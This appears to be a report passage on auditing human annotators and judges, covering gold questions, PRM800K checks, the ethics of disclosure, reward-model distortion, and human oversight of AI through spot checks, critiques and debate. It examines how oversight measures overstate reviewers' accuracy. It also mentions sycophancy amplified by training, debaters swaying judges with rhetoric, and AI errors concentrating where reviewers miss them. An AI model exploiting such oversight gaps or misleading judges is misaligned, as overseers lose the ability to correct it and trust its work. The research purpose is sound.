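The company can also look for changes in how annotators work on ordinary pairs, which have no fixed answer.

Time per item is the easiest measure to record, as long as the clock stops when the annotator leaves the page, but more time does not necessarily mean better judgment. Workers with visible gold drew better boxes in less time, and an annotator who expects a review may spend extra time polishing an explanation.

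Repeated pairs are more informative. The company shows some pairs twice within the same block, a few days apart, and swaps the left and right answers the second time. Under the formula for repeated pairs in the previous section, with δ = 0.1, raising the commitment level from 0.5 to 0.6 should raise the share of repeated choices from 72.5% to 77%. Swapping the answers also exposes annotators who always pick the left one, because they will contradict themselves. Annotators who always pick the longer answer will still look consistent, so the company should also count how often annotators choose the longer answer.

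Position bias is another sign of skimming. Suppose that annotators choose the left answer 80% of the time when they skim and 50% of the time when they judge properly. Overall, they would choose it 65% of the time at a commitment level of 0.5 and 62% at 0.6. That difference is small, but the company can measure it using every pair in the project.

### Reading the results

No single measure settles the matter, so the company should decide beforehand which combinations it will treat as evidence of each effect.

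| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Gold accuracy and repeat consistency rise with the notice, and naming a reviewer doesn't affect disputed pairs | Effort effect | Whether position bias falls |
| Choices on disputed pairs follow the named reviewer, and gold accuracy is steady | Criterion shift | Whether ordinary pairs show the same taste |
| Gold accuracy rises with the notice, but behaviour on ordinary pairs doesn't change | Annotators recognise the gold questions | Time on gold questions and similar ordinary pairs |
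| Time rises with the notice, and nothing else changes | Work on explanations, or pairs on which effort doesn't help | Where in the task the extra time goes |
| Nothing changes | No effect, disbelief, or an expectation of checks everywhere | The confidence interval, and a survey after the test |
| Accuracy rises from week to week with and without the notice | Learning | Whether new annotators improve in the same way |
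| Accuracy falls and left-hand choices rise late in the day, with and without the notice | Fatigue | Whether both recover after a break |
| Work without the notice is better when it follows work with it | Carry-over | Whether the difference fades over the following days |
| More annotators leave when they see the notice | Selection | Results for people who completed both conditions |

Several of these changes can happen at once. A notice that names a reviewer could make annotators more careful and also move their choices towards that reviewer's preferences.

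If weaker annotators quit when they see the notice, average accuracy rises, as it does after dismissals, even if nobody works differently. Comparing each remaining annotator only with themselves removes this false gain. The company should still report how many people left in each condition and why, as McKenzie and colleagues ask of medical trials, because losing annotators would be a drawback of the notice.

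### What the hidden checks in PRM800K can show

Running an experiment takes weeks, so it would be convenient if public data could answer the question. The best candidate may be PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). Labelers read a language model's solutions to maths problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They judged correctness rather than preference, but the quality control was similar.

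Before the main phase, each labeler answered 30 screening questions and had to agree with the researchers' gold labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed in 10 to 20 problems as hidden checks. They used the results to remove labelers whose quality had declined too much and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

The team published the unfiltered data, which contains 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Each record includes an anonymous labeler code, the date, the time spent, and flags that mark screening questions and hidden checks. The published data includes the labels on the checks, although the team left them out when it trained its own models.

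With these flags, an analyst could follow the same labelers across the project to see how their answers to the hidden checks changed, and compare the time they spent on checks and on ordinary solutions. Similar times would suggest that labelers did not recognise the checks, but different times would be harder to interpret, because the team chose ordinary solutions to be convincing but wrong and kept retraining the model that selected them. The records don't include the researchers' verdicts on each step, so agreement could only be measured against other labelers who saw the same solution.

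The flags can't show whether labelers judged differently when they expected a check. The team didn't tell only some labelers about the checks, and the flags were for the researchers' use. If labelers couldn't spot the checks, they were as likely to expect one on an unflagged item as on a flagged item.

Comparing the screening test with the later checks looks more promising, since labelers may have known that they were being tested at the start. But the entry requirement alone would make later scores fall. If each screening question is simply right or wrong, a labeler whose true agreement with the gold labels is 70% has a 28% chance of getting the 23 correct answers needed to pass, and averages 80% when they do. Their later score would then drop by ten points on average without any change in how they work. The removals and the teaching material push later scores up, so a flat trend could hide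 a decline.

PRM800K may be more useful for planning a new test. A researcher could use its labeler codes and dates to estimate how much accuracy varies between people and between periods, and so replace guesses for ρ and η with measured values. The labelers were screened and worked on maths, so differences between annotators in a preference project should be larger.

### Telling annotators about the test

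Not announcing a check is different from saying that there is none. Reid and DeMaster told their observers that nobody could assess their accuracy, and then assessed it. Radford University's *Deception or Incomplete Disclosure in Research* (2024) would class this as deception, which it defines as intentionally misleading people about a key aspect of the research by giving them false information. It classes withholding information as incomplete disclosure.

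The experiment described here needs only incomplete disclosure. In the weeks without a notice, the company says nothing about reviews. It can truthfully tell annotators that Reviewer A will check their work, even though Reviewer B will also score it, as long as it doesn't say that only A will see it.

Which research rules apply depends on who runs the test and why. The main US rules, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. They define research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A private company that only wants to improve its own project may fall outside these rules, but a university partner may be covered.

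*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) argues that people hired only to label training data often aren't human subjects, but that crowdworkers clearly are human subjects if researchers randomly assign them to conditions to learn how best to use them. The same annotators could therefore become research subjects when a study of audit notices begins. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 described an ethics review or an exemption from one.

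The US rules exempt some brief and harmless experiments with adults who agree to take part. If the experiment involves deception, the exemption applies only if participants agree beforehand to be unaware of or misled about its nature or purposes. Universities disagree about whether incomplete disclosure also requires this agreement. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* doesn't require it for an exemption, while William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* does. According to Kaushik and colleagues, an ethics board, not the researchers, has to certify the exemption.

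One way to qualify is to show that disclosing people's responses would not damage their employability or reputation. A list of annotators who do poor work when they think nobody is looking could easily cause such damage. Another way is to record the data so that nobody can readily identify the participants, which would also protect annotators from managers who might want to use the results.

Workplace monitoring rules can apply even if the test isn't research. In the UK, *Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the data protection regulator (the ICO), covers anyone who works on an organisation's behalf. Organisations must tell workers about monitoring except in very exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. Wanting to know how annotators behave when they feel unobserved is very unlikely to qualify. Asking for consent doesn't solve this, because the ICO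 considers it usually unsuitable at work, where people may feel unable to refuse. If monitoring could cost workers money, the organisation may also have to assess the risks to them in advance.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through digital platforms rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The definition quoted in Equinet's *Platform Work Directive* (2024) includes work done entirely online if the platform uses automated monitoring or decision-making, so the directive could cover annotation platforms that score gold questions automatically. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only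 four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, so an annotator's rights may depend on the country for some time.

A general notice at the start of the project would meet many of these concerns. It could state that the company checks some work without marking which items, that it is comparing ways of announcing reviews, and that the test results will not affect anyone's pay or job. The company would explain the full design after the test. Annotators who read the notice may be a little more careful in every block, so the test will probably understate the difference between audited and completely unaudited work. But a company that has to tell annotators about its audits anyway can only use the effect of adding a specific notice, which this test measures.

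## Working out what the effect does to preference data and reward models

These tests may show a company that its annotators take less care when they expect no check, or that some of their choices follow the reviewer's taste. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, less care mostly shrinks the differences between a reward model's scores, while following the reviewer's taste can change which answer scores higher. Collecting more labels doesn't fix the second problem.

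### When annotators take less care

Suppose 80% of careful readers prefer Answer 1 to Answer 2. If annotators judge every item properly (θ = 1), the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If θ falls to 0.6, only 68% of annotators choose Answer 1. It still scores higher, but the gap shrinks to 0.75, a little more than half its earlier size.

| Careful readers who prefer Answer 1 | Share choosing it at θ = 0.6 | Score gap at θ = 1 | Score gap at θ = 0.6 |
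|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |

Reduced care shrinks the reward gap most when the preference is clear. Suppose 95% of careful annotators reject an answer with a dangerous factual error, and 60% reject one with a slightly clumsy sentence. With full care, the reward model penalizes the error about seven times as much as the clumsiness, but at θ = 0.6 only five times as much. At that level of care, a fifth of annotators pick the worse answer by accident, however bad it is, so no reward gap can exceed 1.39.

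These numbers depend on the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a version in which less committed annotators respond more weakly to every difference in quality, so θ multiplies the gap directly and all gaps keep their proportions. This would be nearly harmless, because the last training step balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the company could weaken the penalty by the same factor.

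Both versions preserve the order of the answers if θ is the same on every item, but annotators probably skim long or difficult answers more than short ones. Suppose the company compares a long answer and a short one only with the same reference answer, never with each other. Careful readers prefer the long answer to the reference 80% of the time and the short one 70% of the time. If θ is 0.4 for the long answer and 0.9 for the short one, the recorded shares are 62% and 68%. The reward model then scores the short answer higher, although the long one is better. An audit alone could cause this if annotators expect checks mainly on short factual questions.

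If the company knows θ, it can undo the shrinkage by dividing the distance from 50% by θ, which turns 68% back into 80%. The division also magnifies chance variation, so at θ = 0.6 the company needs nearly four times as many labels to estimate the 80% as precisely as it could with fully careful annotators.

### When annotators adopt the checker's taste

On another pair, annotators using their own judgment would choose Answer 1 60% of the time, but they think the checker would choose it only 20% of the time. If 40% of their answers follow the checker, the share choosing Answer 1 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%. The gap changes from 0.41 in favour of Answer 1 to 0.24 in favour of Answer 2. On this pair, the majority reverses once more than a quarter of the answers follow the checker.

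The next table shows how often a majority vote would pick the answer that most annotators really prefer, assuming independent votes.

| Labels per pair | Less care (68% choose the preferred answer) | Borrowed taste (44% choose it) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 44% |
| 5 | 81% | 39% |
| 25 | 97% | 27% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 11% |

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a shift in one direction, so it only makes the company more certain of the wrong answer. To recover the 60%, the company would have to know the checker's preference on this pair and how many labels followed it. The test that names one of two reviewers can estimate how many labels follow a reviewer's preference, but only on average.

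Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same arithmetic to stress. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained annotators, and strain changes the share of comforting answers they choose by δ, the overall share changes by f × δ. This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured the effect in preference annotation.

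Their paper also explains why a large workforce offers less protection than it seems to. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the data are only as informative as answers from about 48 independent people. The correlation makes a shift harder to measure, though it doesn't cause the shift. Answers from annotators who share a trainer or a reviewer could be correlated in the same way.

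Even a small shift can grow when the reward model trains the language model. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer according to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a reviewer's fondness for warnings moves otherwise even choices to 53%, which gives answers with warnings an extra 0.12 in reward. With λ = 0.1, the odds of a warning rise by a factor of 3.3. If the starting model adds warnings to half of its answers, the trained model adds them to 77%. If it starts at 1%, the share rises only to about 3%.

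Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this that applies to any trait, though they study models that agree with users' false beliefs. Light training makes a trait more common if answers that have it earn a higher average reward, weighted by how often the starting model gives them. Under heavier training, a few answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. A company could penalise warnings in a similar way only if it already knew that warnings were the problem.

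### Correcting a score from recognised checks

Before correcting its labels, the company needs an honest estimate of how careful they are, and accuracy on gold questions will be too high if annotators recognise some of them. Let A be the overall accuracy on gold questions, k the share that annotators recognise, and a_r their accuracy on those. Their accuracy on the rest is

$$a_u = \frac{A - k\,a_r}{1-k}$$

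If A is 90%, annotators recognise half the gold questions, and they get 98% of those right, their accuracy on the gold questions they don't recognise is 82%. This gives θ = 0.64, compared with 0.8 if calculated from the raw score. Among 10,000 ordinary comparisons with equally clear answers, the company should expect about 1,800 wrong labels instead of 1,000.

The correction is sensitive to k. If annotators recognise 70% of the gold questions, the same score implies an accuracy of 71% on the rest. With 200 gold questions and k = 0.5, the 82% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The company could estimate k by asking a separate group of annotators to pick out the gold questions, but it would usually do better to write new ones that nobody can recognise and report accuracy on those alone. Neither method corrects for a criterion shift.

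### Reward models trained on noisy labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of label noise by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Swapping a fraction e of the labels at random has the same effect as θ = 1 − 2e, so a 20% swap rate corresponds to θ = 0.6.

The average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at a swap rate of 16% in a small reward model and 33% in a larger one. The coin-flip formula predicts 22% for a pair that splits 80 to 20 and 15% for one that splits 95 to 5. The formula is roughly right about the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why halving the gap took a higher swap rate in the larger model.

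At a 10% swap rate, the small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay the same while the gaps between scores shrink. The model also changed which answer it scored higher on about 11% of the test pairs, but nearly as many of these changes were towards the recorded choice as away from it, so their effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out. A company that judges its reward model by accuracy alone could easily miss that its annotators had become less careful.

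Label noise does more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. Wu swapped all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which reversed the small model's ranking of 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. This is worrying because annotators who cut corners probably do so most on close pairs, which take the longest to judge. The experiment exaggerates the danger, though, since an annotator who guesses would get only half of those labels wrong.

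Corrections also work better when they allow error rates to differ between items. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped good and bad ratings of single answers at rates that varied by item, and kept 5% of the ratings clean. Without correction, the reward model's predictions on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, were worse than predicting the average every time (R² = −0.187). Correcting with one error rate for all items raised R² to 0.100, and estimating a rate for each item raised it to 0.343. A language model trained with the fully corrected reward model scored 0.794 on a safety test, compared with 0.665 without correction.

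That method needs labels that the company treats as correct, and Pan and colleagues suggest getting them from expert audits. In one of their examples, one answer gives practical help and the other offers sympathy. They treat the practical answer as the true preference and votes for the sympathetic one as noise. This did no harm in the experiment, because the researchers had added the noise themselves. In a real project, the correction could shift the reward model towards the auditor's taste even if no annotator had changed an answer.

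Disagreement is also easy to mistake for error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. But according to Wu, annotators and researchers disagreed 37% of the time on that dataset, so the 39% may include a lot of honest disagreement.

### Filtering and reweighting annotators

A company might prefer to remove unreliable annotators, but this can shift the overall judgments in the data as well as the amount of noise. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the annotators were more lenient on average, so removing them made the data stricter. This wouldn't happen if their inconsistency were only random noise.

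Their finding that filtering reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts is less clear. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 out of 100 as harmful. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. If there were about 150 prompts, 18.6% would be the sum of both counts, and removing the inconsistent annotators would have changed the verdict for only about 11%. The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

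Their measure of inconsistency may also penalise some careful people. It compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a topic, such as animal cruelty, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one topic can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a mild request differently from a graphic one will look less consistent than someone who gives everything on the topic the same high rating.

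Reweighting data is less drastic than removing it. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) alternate between inferring the right label for each pair and estimating how often each annotator gives it. In training, they then give up to twice as much weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree as to evenly split pairs. The method outperformed standard training on the benchmarks they used.

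Weighting annotators by agreement can't separate a shared taste from a correct answer. If seven out of ten annotators copy the reviewer on contested pairs, the method will tend to score the reviewer's choices as correct and rate the other three annotators as unreliable. A company that suspects a criterion shift should check for one before using this kind of weighting.

### Judgments that depend on the setting

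All these corrections assume that annotators have a preference that the audit then distorts, but sometimes they may have none. One annotator in Ghafouri and colleagues' data saw a model answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions and gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two nearly identical requests for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems. The researchers report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness may not fully explain cases like these.

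Wu tested how well annotators know their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs of answers and explained some of their choices. On four pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases, the explanation didn't mention the swap. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Still, explanations of swapped answers were about as long as explanations of real choices and took about as much time to write. An auditor who grades written reasons may therefore be grading a plausible defence of an answer, which is weak evidence of how the annotator chose it.

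How annotators work also affects the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. Guidelines and a description of each task's requirements improved the reward model by 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models raised the gain to 3.2 points. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain is less certain. The tools probably helped annotators check facts, but guidelines can also change what they look for.

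If annotators form some preferences only when asked, no formula can recover what they would "really" have preferred without the audit. The company can only choose the conditions under which people judge and keep them the same for all of its data.

### When a move towards the checker is a fault

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps in judging when a criterion shift needs correcting. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence, or have their own authority to decide how the model should behave.

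If annotators are there to apply the designers' judgment, the company wants their ratings to move towards the auditor's. InstructGPT worked this way, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The shift is still a problem if the auditor has quirks the designers don't share, because these could spread through the whole dataset while agreement scores rise.

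Factual questions are a harder case, because the reviewer may know more than the annotators. If five independent annotators are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right on about 90% of items. If they all copy a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the majority vote is right on 85%. With one label per item, copying the reviewer would instead raise accuracy from 75% to 85%. Teams that pay for several labels per item should therefore worry more about annotators learning a reviewer's views than teams that pay for one.

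Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. If knowing about an audit shifts their judgments, the data becomes a poor sample of that community's views. Coyne argues that companies should not validate such work by checking whether annotators agree with each other or with the designers' gold answers, because people in a community disagree. This objection doesn't apply to gold questions that only test reading.

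Authority is the most demanding role annotators can have. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature whose standing comes from being a random or representative sample of the public. Training annotators to match the designers, or dismissing those who don't, removes the independence that gave their decisions weight. A company that did this and still said its model reflected the public's values would be shifting responsibility to people whose answers it had largely determined.

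Annotators often can't tell which role they have. Coyne notes that an instruction to judge whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use. Some annotators may use their own idea and others what they take to be company policy, which might partly explain why agreement is often low. An overt check with feedback would probably lead annotators to follow company policy, whether or not the company intended this.

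Coyne recommends asking about different qualities separately and choosing the annotators' role for each. The designers can decide whether the model sounds excited or neutral, so annotators can learn that preference from gold questions. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires independent evidence, while judging whether something is offensive requires a sample of the community. Coyne would let a representative group decide on political controversies. The company would still have to decide how much each quality counts towards the final reward, and Coyne notes that this raises the same question of whose judgment to use.

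## Relying on audited human judges to oversee AI systems

Preference annotators mostly compare answers that a careful person can evaluate in a few minutes. AI systems now also write long programs and research reports, and many companies still rely on people to judge their quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. A company can audit only some of these judgments, so its confidence in the rest depends on how reviewers work when they don't expect an audit.

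### Where the audit enters

The simplest arrangement is routine review with spot checks. A person approves or rejects each piece of AI work, and an expert rechecks a sample. The company assumes that reviewers miss errors in the rest of the work about as often as in the sample.

A second AI can also help reviewers by writing a critique, a list of possible faults in the work. The reviewer then decides which faults are real. Researchers usually audit this arrangement by planting errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds. They assume that a reviewer who finds planted errors will also find the first AI's own errors.

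In debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent can point out its flaws. If so, people could judge answers to questions they couldn't answer alone. Researchers audit the judges with questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't. The researchers assume that judges who side with the truth on these questions will also do so when nobody knows the answer.

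### From the audited cases to the rest

Suppose an audit finds that reviewers catch 90% of an AI system's errors. A company that applies this figure to all its work is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. Reviewers caught 90% of the errors that the auditor knows about in the audited work.
2. The auditor knows about all the errors in that work.
3. The rest of the work contains the same kinds of errors.
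4. Reviewers are as careful with the rest as with the audited work.
5. So reviewers catch about 90% of errors everywhere.

The observer experiments of the 1970s are a reason to doubt that people are equally careful with both. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of errors when they expect a check and 70% otherwise, and that they can recognise the 10% of work that the company checks. If the AI makes 1,000 errors, spread evenly over the work, this happens:

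| Work | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisably checked | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Everything else | 900 | 630 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |

The company reports a catch rate of 90%, but the true rate is 72%, so out of 1,000 errors, 280 get through instead of the 100 it expects. Checking 30% of the work would raise the true rate to 76%, but the reported rate would still be 90%, so the company couldn't see the improvement.

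The audited work may also differ from the rest because of how experts choose it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who practised overseeing an AI that graded student tests wanted to focus on extreme cases, such as tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. This is a sensible way to look for errors, but it provides little information about ordinary tests, so a company that wants a catch rate for all its work also needs a random sample.

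When reviewers defer to an auditor, the measured share of errors they catch can rise while the true share falls. Suppose an AI writes research reports with 100 errors, 60 in the code and 40 in the conclusions, and reviewers catch 75% of each kind. The auditor reruns the code but doesn't check whether the conclusions follow from the results. Once reviewers notice this, they adopt the auditor's standard and catch 95% of the code errors but only 25% of the errors in the conclusions. The catch rate measured by the audit rises from 75% to 95%, while the share of all errors caught falls from 75% to 67%.

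### Checking the auditors

An auditor who misses errors makes the reviewers look better, because the company can count only errors that somebody found. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100 errors and the auditor finds half of the other 30, the reported catch rate is 70 out of 85, or 82%. If a careless auditor finds only three of the 30, the reported rate is 96%.

Auditors may also be too generous to their own work. In the experiments behind CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code, contractors inserted bugs into programs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated their own descriptions alongside AI critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contractors typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did.

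A second auditor who works separately can help the company estimate how many errors the first one missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one auditor finds 15 errors that reviewers missed, the other finds 12, and six are on both lists, the total is probably about 15 × 12 / 6 = 30. The method fails if both auditors have the same blind spots. Suppose neither can see 15 of the 30 errors. If the first auditor finds the other 15 and the second finds 12 of those, the estimate is only 15. Adding more auditors with the same training won't reveal the rest. Where possible, the company should check some of the auditors' verdicts against a measurement, for example by running the program, much as engineers in Gujarat measured the same chimneys again.

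### Audits with known errors

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called on social scientists to help AI safety researchers run experiments on human judges. They expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it, so it would work with judges above some level of ability and make matters worse with those below it. Nobody knew which side of that threshold people were on. In one of their informal trials, a layperson judging a debate about theoretical computer science sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed.

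Irving and Askell also recognized why audits of judges are hard to interpret. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant to settle questions whose answers are unknown. They suggested starting with verifiable questions and asked whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in others. More recently, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) describes the human judgments used in AI training as "strikingly under-examined".

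The CriticGPT tests were an early attempt to study reviewers on realistic work. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending about fifty minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

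These models are long out of date, but the study's design has a limitation that still matters. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs people insert differ from those models produce. They also used natural bugs that an annotator had already caught, and these were typically easier for people to spot. A company can't use either set to measure how often its reviewers miss natural bugs that nobody has found.

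Training can widen this gap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if human approval shapes an AI's work, the remaining errors will be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of errors are obvious, they catch 84% overall. If training removes obvious errors until they make up 30% of the total, the catch rate falls to about 57%, although the reviewers are as good as before. An audit that keeps using its old planted errors would still measure a catch rate of 84%.

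### How human judges have done in debates

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The debaters had information that the judges lacked. Some judges erred because they misread the debate or overlooked key evidence, and an audit might reduce such mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy.

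*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges that found no overall advantage for simple forms of oversight over consultation, in which the AI simply gives its own best answer. When the AI is very accurate, people can do well by agreeing with it, which is a problem for an audit that counts correct verdicts. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will score 95% while catching no errors. The audit should therefore report separately how reviewers did when the AI was wrong.

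In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgments on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but stayed about the same with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

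The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the judges had started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about ten points either way. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people who have read a debate are reliable enough to train an AI.

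Debaters can also sway judges who are paying attention. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate. Participants earned a bonus for a correct verdict, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Rhetorical changes to one side's arguments still moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training a system to win debates would reward such rhetoric, and checking whether judges had read the text would not reveal the problem.

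### What a debate safety case assumes about people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It sets out what a company would need to show about an AI that does AI research inside the company and has learned honesty through debate. They say the argument would not be strong with current techniques.

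In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, an AI model that imitates human judges decides the debates. The argument therefore holds only if human judgments have limited systematic error and the model adds little error of its own. They expect random mistakes to cancel out during training. Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, similarly distinguish noise, which more samples can overcome, from systematic error, which the design of the debate has to withstand.

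Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to evaluate the judges. In a field like mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with the truth, though the results might not carry over to questions that nobody can verify. For such questions, they could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, but they might miss biases that nobody has identified. It is also unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

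Careless judges can also make systematic errors, which is a further problem if judges treat trial debates as tests. Suppose judges who read properly side with the honest debater 80% of the time, while judges who skim follow whoever sounds more confident and side with the honest debater only 30% of the time.

| Debates | Share judged properly | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 90% | 75% |
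| Routine, skimmers follow confidence | 30% | 45% |
| Routine, skimmers choose at random | 30% | 59% |

If judges who skim choose at random, the honest debater still wins more often than not, and training can average out the noise, as assumed in the sketch. But if they favor the more confident debater, training on the routine verdicts rewards lying, even though the honest debater won three-quarters of the trial debates. An AI that learned to imitate the routine verdicts would make the same mistake.

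One round of trials before deployment would not be enough, because judges may become less careful after months of routine work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that alignment safety cases in general tend to justify a finished system, while established safety practice is to consider hazards throughout a system's life.

### Unannounced random audits

A company can choose the audited work at random and leave it unmarked. Even if this makes no reviewer more careful, it makes the measurement more accurate. In the example with 1,000 errors, reviewers who can't tell which work is audited might catch 70% of errors in both audited and unaudited work, and the audit would then correctly measure 70%.

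There is better evidence that random audits measure how well judges work than that they motivate judges to work better. In most of the observer studies, agreement was lower in covert checks than in overt ones, but Taplin and Reid's observers got worse after training even though they knew they might be checked at random. The pollution auditors in Gujarat did become more honest under random checks, though other rules changed at the same time.

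Random audits of rare errors are expensive. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the standard result that the number of human verdicts needed is p(1 − p)/s², where p is the rate to be measured and s is the standard error the company will accept. To measure a catch rate of 70% with a standard error of two percentage points, the company needs verdicts on 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.02² = 525 errors. If 5% of the AI's outputs contain an error, its experts would have to examine about 10,500 outputs to find that many. The paper also shows that AI judges can lower the cost, but only if calibrating them takes few enough human verdicts.

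Planted errors would also reduce the cost, but they may be unlike the AI's own errors. A company could lessen this problem by taking errors that were found only after several people had approved the work and showing them, unmarked, to other reviewers.

### Several independent judges

If three reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, and the company investigates everything that any of them flags, together they catch 97%. But if 20% of errors are invisible to all three, and each reviewer still catches 70% of the total, together they catch just under 80%, and adding similar reviewers could never raise that above 80%. Voudouris similarly argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on juries for AI debates, that juries help when jurors' mistakes are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify a bias that jurors share.

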